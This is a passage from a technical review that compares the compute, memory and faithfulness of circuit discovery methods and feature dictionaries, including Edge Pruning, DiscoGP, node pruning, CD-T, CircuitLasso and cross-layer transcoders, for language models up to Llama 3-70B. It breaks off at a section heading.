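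Repeated runs with the same task and prompts but different random starting points give a more informative baseline for circuit overlap than a random set of edges, which is easy to beat. The two CodeLlama circuits share 653 of the 1,852 edges that appear in either one, an overlap of about 35%. On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 starting points on each of three tasks, and pairs of circuits for the same task usually overlapped by 50% to 70%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found a lowest overlap of 34% between repeated runs on the IOI task. If repeated runs on CodeLlama-13B varied this much, some of the difference between the instruction and examples circuits would come from chance rather than from the prompts. Checking this would take several more runs for each prompt style at 1,120 GPU-hours per run, while the whole study used about 5,000 GPU-hours.

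The overlap also depends on the training objective. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* replaced KL divergence with a loss based only on the right answer, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits fell from 34% to 6.4%, while average accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. Fewer circuits can match the model's output probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Some of the 653 shared edges may therefore help to reproduce the overall output distribution instead of evaluating expressions.

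### Explaining a thousand edges

Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small part of the circuits. They describe two attention heads that together could compute the value of an expression such as "True and False". At the operator, a head in layer 8 attends to the previous token, which here is the first operand. At the second operand, a head in layer 10 attends back to the operator and reads what the first head wrote there.

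The same attention pattern appears when the first operand is a long expression in brackets, whose value the model may not have computed yet. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model may predict this value, start the next step and check the prediction later, which would let it do both steps in parallel. They have not tested this idea with interventions. They found the circuit too large to draw in full and left a complete description to future work.

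Even a faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model works, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. On GPT-2 small, they removed each edge of a circuit both from the circuit and from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the model's backup components. They therefore recommend checking any explanation on the full model, which takes little computation once a researcher has a specific claim to test.

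### Masking weights as well as edges

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiscoGP, which trains masks for a model's weights and edges together. DiscoGP sets removed edges to zero instead of giving them corrupted values. The remaining subnetwork, which Yu and colleagues call a sheaf, has to perform the task with the rest of the model switched off. On the IOI task, DiscoGP's sheaf in GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights.

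Like Edge Pruning, DiscoGP draws random masks, but it rounds each one to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and uses the gradient of the unrounded value in the backward pass. Its loss has three terms. The first trains the sheaf, the part of the model that is kept, to match the full model's answer, and the second penalises the sheaf's size. The third pushes the output of the rest of the model towards chance when the sheaf is removed, so that the sheaf doesn't leave out important parts. Computing the third term requires running the rest of the model, which adds a forward and a backward pass to each step.

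DiscoGP's use of zeros saves memory because the program doesn't need to store a corrupted run, but its weight masks use far more memory than edge masks. At 16 bytes per trained number, masks for all the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take 208 GB, compared with 62 MB for CodeLlama-13B's edges. DiscoGP therefore loses one of the main advantages of circuit discovery over ordinary training.

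Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because corrupted values still carry a lot of information. On the IOI task, the clean and corrupted activations passing along edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. However, this similarity is deliberate, since researchers match the two prompts as closely as they can.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* objects that removing activations takes a model far from its normal operation. Training may then assemble a new solution from the model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses. Some evidence supports this concern. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used DiscoGP to find two IOI sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both choose the right name every time but share only 96 edges.

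Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested this more directly in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. They ran DiscoGP on HuBERT, a trained speech model, and on a copy with random weights. The task was to tell 15 vowels apart, where guessing would score about 7%. The trained model's circuit scored 89.2% and the random model's scored 77.3%. Wei and colleagues emphasise the gap between these scores, which shows that the circuits use what the model learned. But the random model's score also shows that choosing masks can create most of an ability that the network never had. Edge Pruning is less able to do this because it leaves the weights intact and uses corrupted values, but it still trains millions of masks.

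### Dropping long-range edges

Wei and colleagues also tried to reduce DiscoGP's memory use. With edge masks switched on, neither HuBERT nor Llama 3.2-1B fitted on a 24 GB GPU. They attribute this to quartic growth in the number of edge masks, which scales as H² × L² for a model with L layers and H heads per layer. Doubling both layers and heads multiplies the number of masks by about 16.

Their variant keeps masks on each head's query, key and value inputs only for the two most recent layers, and sets the contributions of all earlier layers to zero. MLPs and the final output still receive input from all earlier components. The number of masks then grows as H² × L + H × L², which is cubic, so doubling both layers and heads multiplies it by about 8. By Wei and colleagues' formula, the count falls from 32,491 to about 12,400 in GPT-2 small, from 386,713 to 106,000 in Llama 3.2-1B, and from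 39.7 million to 2.2 million in Llama 3-70B.

The masks for Llama 3.2-1B take up only 386,713 × 16 bytes ≈ 6 MB. If the program stored each edge's masked contribution as a separate vector, memory would grow in proportion to the number of edges. This model would then need 386,713 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 GB per token, enough to fill a 24 GB GPU with a 16-token prompt. Storing each output once and forming the sums by matrix multiplication would take about 2 MB per token for the outputs. If DiscoGP does store the contributions separately, rewriting that step could save more memory than dropping edges, without restricting the circuit.

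The table gives test accuracy for the two speech models in the study, first with all edges available and then with the limit on heads.

| Task | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced sounds | 96.9% → 97.4% | 97.7% → 96.1% |
| Vowels | 89.2% → 84.5% | 85.6% → 90.0% |
| Consonants | 79.4% → 71.3% | 81.2% → 83.6% |
| Keywords | 91.4% → 91.1% | 94.1% → 93.6% |
| Emotions | 63.5% → 60.7% | 64.0% → 64.8% |
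| Fake speech | 96.0% → 95.8% | 88.7% → 95.0% |

Average accuracy over the six tasks falls by 2.6 percentage points in HuBERT and rises by 2.0 in Wav2Vec 2.0. Limiting the MLPs in the same way does much more damage, reducing HuBERT's accuracy on consonants to 8.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that heads mainly route information, whereas MLPs store it. They report that limiting only the heads was also the best compromise in GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

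Wei and colleagues say that the variant does not change the circuits it discovers, but the limit rules out many possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a sheaf of just three edges that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of a head ten layers later, and from that head to the output. The variant would delete the middle edge. Training might find another route with similar accuracy, but the result would not reveal this direct connection. The limit excludes more connections in deeper models. In an 80-layer model, a head in the last layer could read the outputs of only two layers.

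### Masking nodes instead of edges

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* avoids the separate sums by masking each node's output instead of its edges. Every later node then receives the same mixture of clean and corrupted values from that node, so the program can add the mixture to a single running sum. The program needs one sum for the masked run and another for the corrupted run, however many nodes the model has.

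The method trains masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons at the same time. If a block's mask falls to zero, everything inside the block is also removed. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 masks, nearly all of them for neurons. Masking the edges between its heads and MLP blocks takes fewer masks, 32,491, but masking the edges between all those neurons would take hundreds of millions or more.

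The paper compares the time and memory that four methods need on GPT-2 small.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |

EAP used 72.8 GB because the program loaded the whole dataset as one batch. It can get the same result with much less memory by processing a few prompt pairs at a time and adding up the scores. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues had already published for an H100, so they may not be new measurements. The node-pruning experiments ran on an older A100, so their times may not be directly comparable. *PAHQ* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit searches with mixed-precision arithmetic, also reports 33 GB for Edge Pruning on the IOI task, but a running time of about 3.5 hours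 on a single H20 GPU.

Node pruning is faster than Edge Pruning because each step takes less time, even though it takes more steps. With 200 training examples in batches of 32, its 500 passes through the data amount to about 3,500 steps, each taking 0.1 seconds. Edge Pruning's 3,000 steps took 0.9 seconds each.

The low memory use let the method run on Llama 3.1-8B with one 40 GB GPU. On the IOI task, it removed 91% of the model's 1,024 heads, leaving about 92, but only 28% of the MLP blocks. The program loads two copies of the model, one with masks and one without. Their weights take 2 × 8 billion × 2 bytes = 32 GB, which must have been most of the GPU's memory use. A single copy could replace both, since setting every mask to 1 restores the original model. For Llama 3-70B, this would reduce the memory needed for weights from 280 GB to 140 GB.

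Node pruning gives less detail than Edge Pruning about how the parts of a circuit connect. On GPT-2 small, its IOI circuit also matched the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, although both circuits chose the right name about 95% of the time.

A second stage can choose which connections between the surviving nodes to keep. When the researchers trained edge masks on the surviving part of GPT-2 small, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1% on the IOI task. This took only 1.3 GB of extra memory, because so few nodes were left. If 9% of the nodes in Llama 3-70B survived the first stage, about 320,000 edges (0.09² × 39.7 million) would connect them, fewer than in the full graph of Llama 3.2-1B. Storing the nodes' separate outputs would take about 8 MB per token instead of 85 MB. However, as in any search that starts with nodes,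 the second stage cannot restore a node that the first removed by mistake.

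## Scoring connections without interventions

The searches described so far compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one, either by patching activations or by estimating what a patch would do. Four other methods look for structure in a model's ordinary computation, such as the vectors that heads add to the residual stream or activations that rise and fall together. The main objection to these methods is that they measure association rather than causal effect. A head can add a large vector that no later component uses, and two features can be active together because both respond to the same word. Only interventions can show how often this happens, so the evidence for each method depends on how well researchers have used them to test its results.

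### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) requires the least compute of the four methods, with one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. Its nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token, before and after every attention and MLP block. Each state is the sum of the previous state and the block's output, and the terms of this sum are the edges. An attention head contributes one term for each token it attends to.

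The importance of a term depends on how close it is to the sum. If y is the sum and zⱼ is one of its terms,

proximity of zⱼ = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − zⱼ‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all the terms gives the importance. Suppose y = (3, 2) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, 0). The proximities are 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, so the importances are 0.8 and 0.2. A term that points away from the sum gets zero, even if it decides the model's answer. The search starts at the last token's final state, keeps the edges above a threshold such as 0.04, and follows them back to the input.

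Edges join only successive states, so their number grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of layers. For a 64-token prompt, Llama 3-70B has 80 layers × 64 heads × (64 × 65 / 2) token pairs ≈ 10.6 million attention edges. At about four operations for each of a vector's 8,192 entries, scoring all the edges takes 10.6 million × 4 × 8,192 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, or 4% of a forward pass. One layer's terms take up 2.2 GB, and the program can discard them before it starts the next layer. However, every route runs through the shared sum, so the graph doesn't show which earlier head wrote the information that a later head read.

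On 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the method took 5 seconds, about a hundredth of the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues had reported for ACDC. But EAP also takes only seconds on models of this size.

The routes mostly ran through heads from the known IOI circuit. They also included several heads that were active on almost every prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. Without such a comparison, the method finds everything that contributes to a prediction, including general language processing.

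The method can also run on ordinary text because it needs no matched prompts. Ferrando and Voita applied it to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 web sentences. Heads that mainly read the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general text. At the first full stop in a text, most middle layers added almost nothing to the residual stream. These results show where large contributions occur, but Ferrando and Voita did not disable the heads to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

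*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested the method causally. It adapted the method to score edges between components, then measured the faithfulness of circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The benchmark score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over this range, so zero is best.

| Task and model | Random edges | Information flow routes | EAP-IG |
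|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes beat random edges in eight of the eleven combinations of task and model, but lost on IOI in both of the larger models. This may be partly because the general-purpose heads behave almost identically on clean and corrupted prompts, so including them uses up edges without improving the score. Whatever their cause, the losses on IOI support the objection about association.

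### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition traces one head's contribution through the rest of the network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts this older technique to transformers as CD-T. CD-T splits a head's output into an irrelevant part γ, usually the head's mean output on corrupted prompts, and a relevant part β, the difference between the output and that mean. It then uses fixed rules to propagate both parts through each later layer.

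For a linear layer, the program multiplies each part by the weights and divides the bias between them in proportion to their size. Attention also multiplies activations together, for example a query and a key:

(β₁ + γ₁) × (β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + three terms that contain γ

CD-T counts only β₁β₂ as relevant. For the softmax, it computes attention weights from the relevant scores alone, then subtracts them from the real weights to get γ.

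The decomposition is exact in the sense that the two parts always add up to the real activation, but the relevant part is not the effect of removing the head. In the earlier example, a node multiplies the entries of its input (3, 2), and head A accounts for (1, 0.5) of that input. The relevant part of the product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while corrupting A lowers the product by 3. Head B affects only one entry, so its relevant part is zero, although corrupting it also changes the product by 3. By the same rule, a head that acts only on another head's queries gets no credit for that effect. Hsu and colleagues still found the IOI heads that act on the name movers' queries, presumably because their outputs also enter the name movers' values.

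CD-T starts its search with the model's output as the target. It decomposes every earlier head, selects those with the largest relevant parts at the target, makes them the new targets and repeats. A final stage removes heads if the circuit scores better without them. This stage runs the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, so CD-T uses interventions, but only to test heads it has already selected.

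One decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass and less than three times the memory, but the search needs one for every head in every round. For Llama 3-70B on 200 prompts of 64 tokens, a round takes up to 5,120 × 4.48 GPU-seconds ≈ 6.4 GPU-hours, about the same as patching every head and MLP once. Each decomposition gives more information than a patch scored only at the output, because it measures the head's contribution to every later node. Treating each token position as a separate node would multiply the time by up to 64.

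Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T reduced circuit discovery from hours with ACDC to seconds, and that EAP was about as fast as CD-T. They tested only attention heads, in GPT-2 small and a four-layer model. Measured against circuits that researchers had found by hand, CD-T's rankings had an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. When they added heads in order of importance and ablated the rest, CD-T reached the full model's score with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. The circuits found by hand still did better than those from either method at the same size. These results are good causal evidence for small models, but nobody has shown that the rules work equally well through 80 layers or when the circuit includes MLPs.

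### Regressing later activations on earlier ones

CircuitLasso, proposed by Yin and colleagues, finds circuits using the Lasso, a form of linear regression. It runs the model on M prompts, averages each activation over the tokens, and fits a regression that predicts every later activation from all the earlier ones. The Lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The remaining coefficients are the circuit's edges. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

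With L locations in the model and d numbers at each, location ℓ has (ℓ − 1) × d predictors for each of its d values. Adding up over the locations gives L(L − 1)d²/2 coefficients. Each optimisation step uses every prompt, and getting within ε of the best solution takes about 1/√ε steps, so the computation grows as

M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

The amount of computation therefore still grows quadratically with the number of locations. With one attention output and one MLP output per layer, Llama 3-70B has 160 locations and 160 × 159 / 2 × 8,192² ≈ 850 billion coefficients, 12 times as many as the model has parameters. The program can fit each location separately, but the last location alone has 10.7 billion coefficients, which take up 43 GB at 4 bytes each. Each value at that location has 1.3 million possible predictors, so with a few hundred prompts, many different sets of edges would fit equally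 well.

Yin and colleagues derive when CircuitLasso takes less computation than EAP-IG. For a model with S layers whose MLPs are f times as wide as the residual stream, the prompt length n must satisfy one of two conditions:

- if n is much smaller than d, n > L(L − 1) / (24 × S × (2 + f) × √ε)
- if n is much larger than d, n > √(L(L − 1) × d / (24 × S × √ε))

Longer prompts favour CircuitLasso because it averages over tokens before fitting, while gradient methods process every token again. For the 160 locations above, with f = 4 and √ε = 0.01, the first condition requires about 25,440 / (24 × 80 × 6 × 0.01) ≈ 221 tokens. The formula leaves out constant factors and counts only one of EAP-IG's five gradient calculations. Including all five would lower the threshold to about 44 tokens, still well above the 16 tokens in an IOI prompt.

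Yin and colleagues tested accuracy on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 of the synthetic models and one IOI model. The error is the number of missing and spurious edges combined.

| Method | Mean error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate, but the benchmark is a weak test of both. The 16 synthetic circuits average only 3.3 edges, so a method that returned no edges would have a mean error of 3.3. On these 16, CircuitLasso's mean error is 2.3 and EAP-IG's is 2.2. CircuitLasso found none of the true edges in four of the models, and EAP-IG missed them all in one.

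The largest model in the study is Gemma-2-9B, where CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and a patching-based method called SHIFT took 908. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies after training on data in which profession and gender were correlated. Both methods looked for sparse autoencoder features that encoded gender, so that the researchers could remove them. CircuitLasso regressed profession on the features of a single layer, which amounts to training a sparse linear classifier. After the removal, its predictions were somewhat more accurate than SHIFT's (81.5% against 77.1%), but the experiment doesn't test whether CircuitLasso can find connections between layers in a model this large.

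Connecting features across layers requires far more coefficients. Yin and colleagues connected them in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features per layer. Each pair of layers has 32,768² ≈ 1.07 billion possible connections, and they fitted coefficients only for the 11 pairs of adjacent layers.

The resulting graph connects a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often appear in the same sentence, as in one of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry". They warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects.

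They also tested the circuits by ablating features in GPT-2 small, and the results were comparable to SHIFT's, which supports the choice of features. Their test of individual edges is less informative, because it deletes coefficients from the regression instead of blocking connections in the language model. It shows which edges matter to the regression's predictions, so the spurious link could pass it.

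### Shared directions in the gradients

*Beyond Patching* introduced the fourth method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. Rewording a prompt should change some of the gradient at random but leave the part that reflects the task the same. SCA takes 100 examples of a task, each in five wordings, and computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. It averages the five gradients for each example, then analyzes each layer's attention heads and MLP separately.

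For each of these blocks, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation among the 100 averaged gradients. A head's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples. The second measures how large a share of the main directions falls on the head's weights, relative to the number of those weights. SCA therefore ranks nodes but doesn't identify edges.

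SCA relies on weight gradients, which most circuit discovery methods don't need, and storing them takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has 84 million weights in the parts that SCA analyses. The averaged gradients take 100 × 84 million × 4 bytes ≈ 34 GB, and storing the gradient for every wording at 2 bytes per weight takes another 84 GB.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.5–3 minutes | 2.5–5 minutes |
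| GPU memory | 1–2 GB | 2–3 GB |
| Host memory | about 50 GB | about 75 GB |
| Scratch space | about 80 GB | about 130 GB |

GPU memory stays low because the GPU only computes the gradients, and the main processor does the rest. But the other two requirements grow with the number of weights. If SCA analysed all 70 billion weights of Llama 3-70B, the averaged gradients would take 28 TB and the separate copies 70 TB. Processing one layer at a time would reduce the averaged gradients to about 350 GB, but SCA would have to repeat the gradient calculations or read the gradients back from disk. *Beyond Patching* leaves models with billions of parameters to future work.

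The paper checks SCA's rankings by patching. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, corrupting the top-ranked heads damaged the behaviour about as much as corrupting the heads that EAP and EAP-IG ranked highest. All of SCA's top ten heads for IOI belong to the known circuit. Ranking heads by gradient size alone did worse, so the shared directions carry useful information.

The results on Pythia-160M were less consistent. SCA picked out groups of heads as specific to IOI and to a task about the colours of objects. Restricting the residual stream to those heads' main directions changed the logit difference by less than 0.1 on all twelve tasks tested, including these two. In GPT-2 small, the same test on the IOI group raised the logit difference on IOI by 0.67. A strong shared gradient can therefore point to heads whose causal role the follow-up test cannot confirm.

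### Checking candidates by patching

Interventions don't always find the best circuit. When Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by patching each one individually, the resulting circuits for IOI in Qwen-2.5-0.5B scored 0.49, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.02 (lower is better). They used fewer examples for patching because it was so slow, which may explain some of the gap. Interactions between edges may also contribute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, runs several faithfulness checks because changing how the rest of the model is ablated can reverse the ranking of two methods.

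Still, checking a short list of candidates takes little computation. For Llama 3-70B and 200 prompt pairs, a faithfulness test of a finished circuit takes three passes, or about 13 GPU-seconds, and patching the top 100 heads individually takes about 7.5 GPU-minutes. These checks require someone to write matched prompts, which information flow routes and SCA otherwise don't need. Patching the candidates also can't recover edges that the scoring method missed, and missed edges accounted for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the synthetic InterpBench models.

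## Building graphs of learned features

Circuits of heads, MLPs and neurons are hard to explain partly because most neurons, and many heads, respond to several unrelated concepts. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Many researchers therefore build circuits from features learned by sparse autoencoders or similar networks, which are often called dictionaries. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as accounting or the end of a line of poetry, which makes them easier to interpret as nodes.

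Using features shifts much of the computation from searching for circuits to training the feature dictionaries, because they can have more parameters than the model. Once the dictionaries are trained, tracing a short prompt takes minutes and needs no corrupted prompt.

### Three kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x and computes

f = σ(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × f + b_dec

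The function σ sets small values to zero, so most entries of f are zero. Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix W_enc that determines when it is active and a column in the decoder matrix W_dec that is the direction it adds to the output. Training minimises the difference between x̂ and x, plus a penalty on the number of active features.

SAE features are hard to connect into circuits, because an MLP between two of them can combine its inputs in complicated ways. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. Like an SAE, it has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each active feature then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the feature's activation, to the residual stream.

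With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears as a different feature in many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) × f_k

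A concept that persists through ten layers can then be one node instead of ten, but its feature needs ten decoder vectors.

### The compute for training

Training has two main costs, running the frozen model to produce activations and training the dictionary on them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, estimate the total for SAEs or per-layer transcoders as

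2 × N × D + 6 × P × D

where N is the number of model parameters, D the number of tokens and P the number of dictionary parameters. With L layers of width d and F features per layer, P = 2 × L × d × F.

One example is a model with 7.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 3,584. With 8,192 features per layer, the dictionaries have 2 × 28 × 3,584 × 8,192 ≈ 1.64 billion parameters. On 380 million tokens, running the model takes 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and training the dictionaries takes 3.7 × 10¹⁸, for a total of 9.5 × 10¹⁸. A GPU delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second would finish in 6.6 hours. Four times as many features would raise the total to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

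Measured training times can be fairly close to such estimates. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders on the difference between the MLPs of a base model and those of a version trained to reason. Their loss requires extra passes through the model, which raises the estimate to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At 40% of an A100's peak, that would take about 107 GPU-hours. The training actually took 216 (two A100s for four and a half days). This gap is much smaller than in the measured ACDC runs, probably because dictionary training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the same method took 603 GPU-hours on H200s.

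### Why cross-layer transcoders are so large

A CLT has one encoder for each layer. The features of layer 1 need decoders for all L layers, those of layer 2 for L − 1, and so on, which makes L(L+1)/2 decoders. Each encoder or decoder has d × F parameters, so

CLT parameters = d × F × [L + L(L+1)/2]

A cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer has 2,048 × 65,536 × (16 + 136) ≈ 20 billion parameters for Llama 3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of width 2,048. This is about 16 times as many parameters as the model has. For Llama 3-70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, the transcoder would have 8,192 × 65,536 × (80 + 3,240) ≈ 1.8 trillion parameters, while per-layer transcoders with as many features would have 86 billion.

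The table uses 65,536 features per layer, 1 billion training tokens and GPUs that deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second. It assumes the program multiplies by every decoder column, including those of inactive features.

| Model | Per-layer parameters | CLT parameters | Per-layer training | CLT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 4.3 billion | 20 billion | 20 GPU-hours | 87 GPU-hours |
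| Llama 3-8B | 17 billion | 150 billion | 83 GPU-hours | 640 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3-70B | 86 billion | 1.8 trillion | 455 GPU-hours | 7,500 GPU-hours |

The difference in memory matters even more. Training a transcoder for one layer of Llama 3-70B takes 17 GB at 16 bytes per trained parameter, so a researcher can train the 80 transcoders one after another on one GPU. The layers of a CLT have to train together, because each reconstructed output is a sum over features from many layers. The CLT's parameters, gradients and optimizer averages take 28.5 TB, which would require 357 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

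Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published estimates of the compute needed to train CLTs for two open models from Google. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train on 1 billion tokens, or about 210 hours on one H100 at 50% of its peak throughput. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features takes 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train on 3 billion tokens, or 3,844 H100-hours. The formula above gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ and 7.3 × 10²¹, within about 6% of these estimates. Anthropic's own CLTs were larger. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

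CLTs are at less of a disadvantage than the table suggests, because they need fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that on an 18-layer model, CLTs trained with the same amount of compute as per-layer transcoders matched them on some measures and beat them on others. The number of decoders per feature grows with the number of layers, so the result could be different at 80 layers.

Neither kind of transcoder can save enough search time over EAP to make up for the time spent training it. EAP scores the edges of Llama 3-70B in about 34 GPU-seconds, and training per-layer transcoders for that model takes as much GPU time as 48,000 such searches. The argument for transcoders is instead that they make circuits easier to explain.

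### Training a CLT on Llama 3.2-1B

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training CLTs and used it on Llama 3.2-1B. With 65,536 features per layer and 300 million tokens of web text, training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The formula gives 3.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would take 26 GPU-hours at the usual rate, about a fifth of the actual figure.

The software divides the features among the GPUs. Each GPU stores the encoders and decoders for its share and uses them to compute part of every layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts. In data parallelism, which is more common, each GPU holds a full copy of the CLT and processes different text. Here a full copy would take 20 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 326 GB, about four times the memory of an H100.

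Dividing the features also makes the GPUs exchange more data. For every token, they must add up reconstructions for all 16 layers instead of one. Ameisen and colleagues report that in their similar set-up, CLTs and per-layer transcoders need the same number of FLOPs per GPU, but CLTs need more network bandwidth by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. In an 80-layer model, the connections between GPUs could therefore limit training speed.

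Multiplying by every decoder column wastes computation when nearly all features are zero. CLT-Forge can instead look up the columns of the active features and add only those. This is faster only if few enough features are active, because the look-ups use the GPU less efficiently than one large multiplication. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, as in the Llama run, the two methods take equal time at about 100 active features. The number of active features fell below that a third of the way through the run, and CLT-Forge switches methods automatically when this happens.

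The software can also save the model's activations to disk, so that it doesn't have to rerun the model each time it reuses a token. Saved activations are easier to shuffle, and Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled tokens gave significantly worse results. CLT-Forge stores each number in 8 bits and compresses the files, which reduced the cache for this run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%. Llama 3-70B produces 20 times as many numbers per token (five times the layers and four times the width), so 300 million tokens would take about 400 TB uncompressed or 80 TB compressed.

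Features also need labels. CLT-Forge runs millions of tokens through the model, records the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and can ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. With 65,536 features per layer, Llama 3-70B would have 5.2 million features. If each description took 2,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, labelling would take 5.2 million × 2,000 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. That is more than twice the estimate for training the per-layer transcoders, so it makes sense to label only the features that appear in a graph someone wants to read.

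### Gemma Scope 2

Most researchers would rather download dictionaries than train them. Google DeepMind released one collection, Gemma Scope, in 2024. Synced (2024) reports that it contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that training them used over 20% of the compute for GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, or 44,000 GPU-hours at the usual rate. This is slightly less than the minimum of 49,000 GPU-hours for finding one circuit in Llama 3-70B by testing every edge.

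Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters. The accompanying technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five models, but CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models have no CLTs because these would need so many parameters. The 27B model has 62 layers of width 5,376, so by the formula above, a CLT with 65,536 features per layer would have 5,376 × 65,536 × (62 + 1,953) ≈ 710 billion parameters.

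Even for the small models, McDougall and colleagues avoided training CLTs from scratch. They started with features from the trained single-layer dictionaries, choosing from the earliest layers first. After choosing each feature, they excluded the most similar features in later layers so that the CLT would not begin with many copies of the same concept. They then trained the combined dictionary, gradually reducing the number of active features over 50,000 steps. This shortens the whole process because single-layer dictionaries are quicker to train and easier to run in parallel. They also used code that skips inactive features, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, although the number of parameters still grows with the square.

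Other groups have also released CLTs, including those for Llama 3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. Both models are far smaller than one with 70 billion parameters.

### Tracing one prompt

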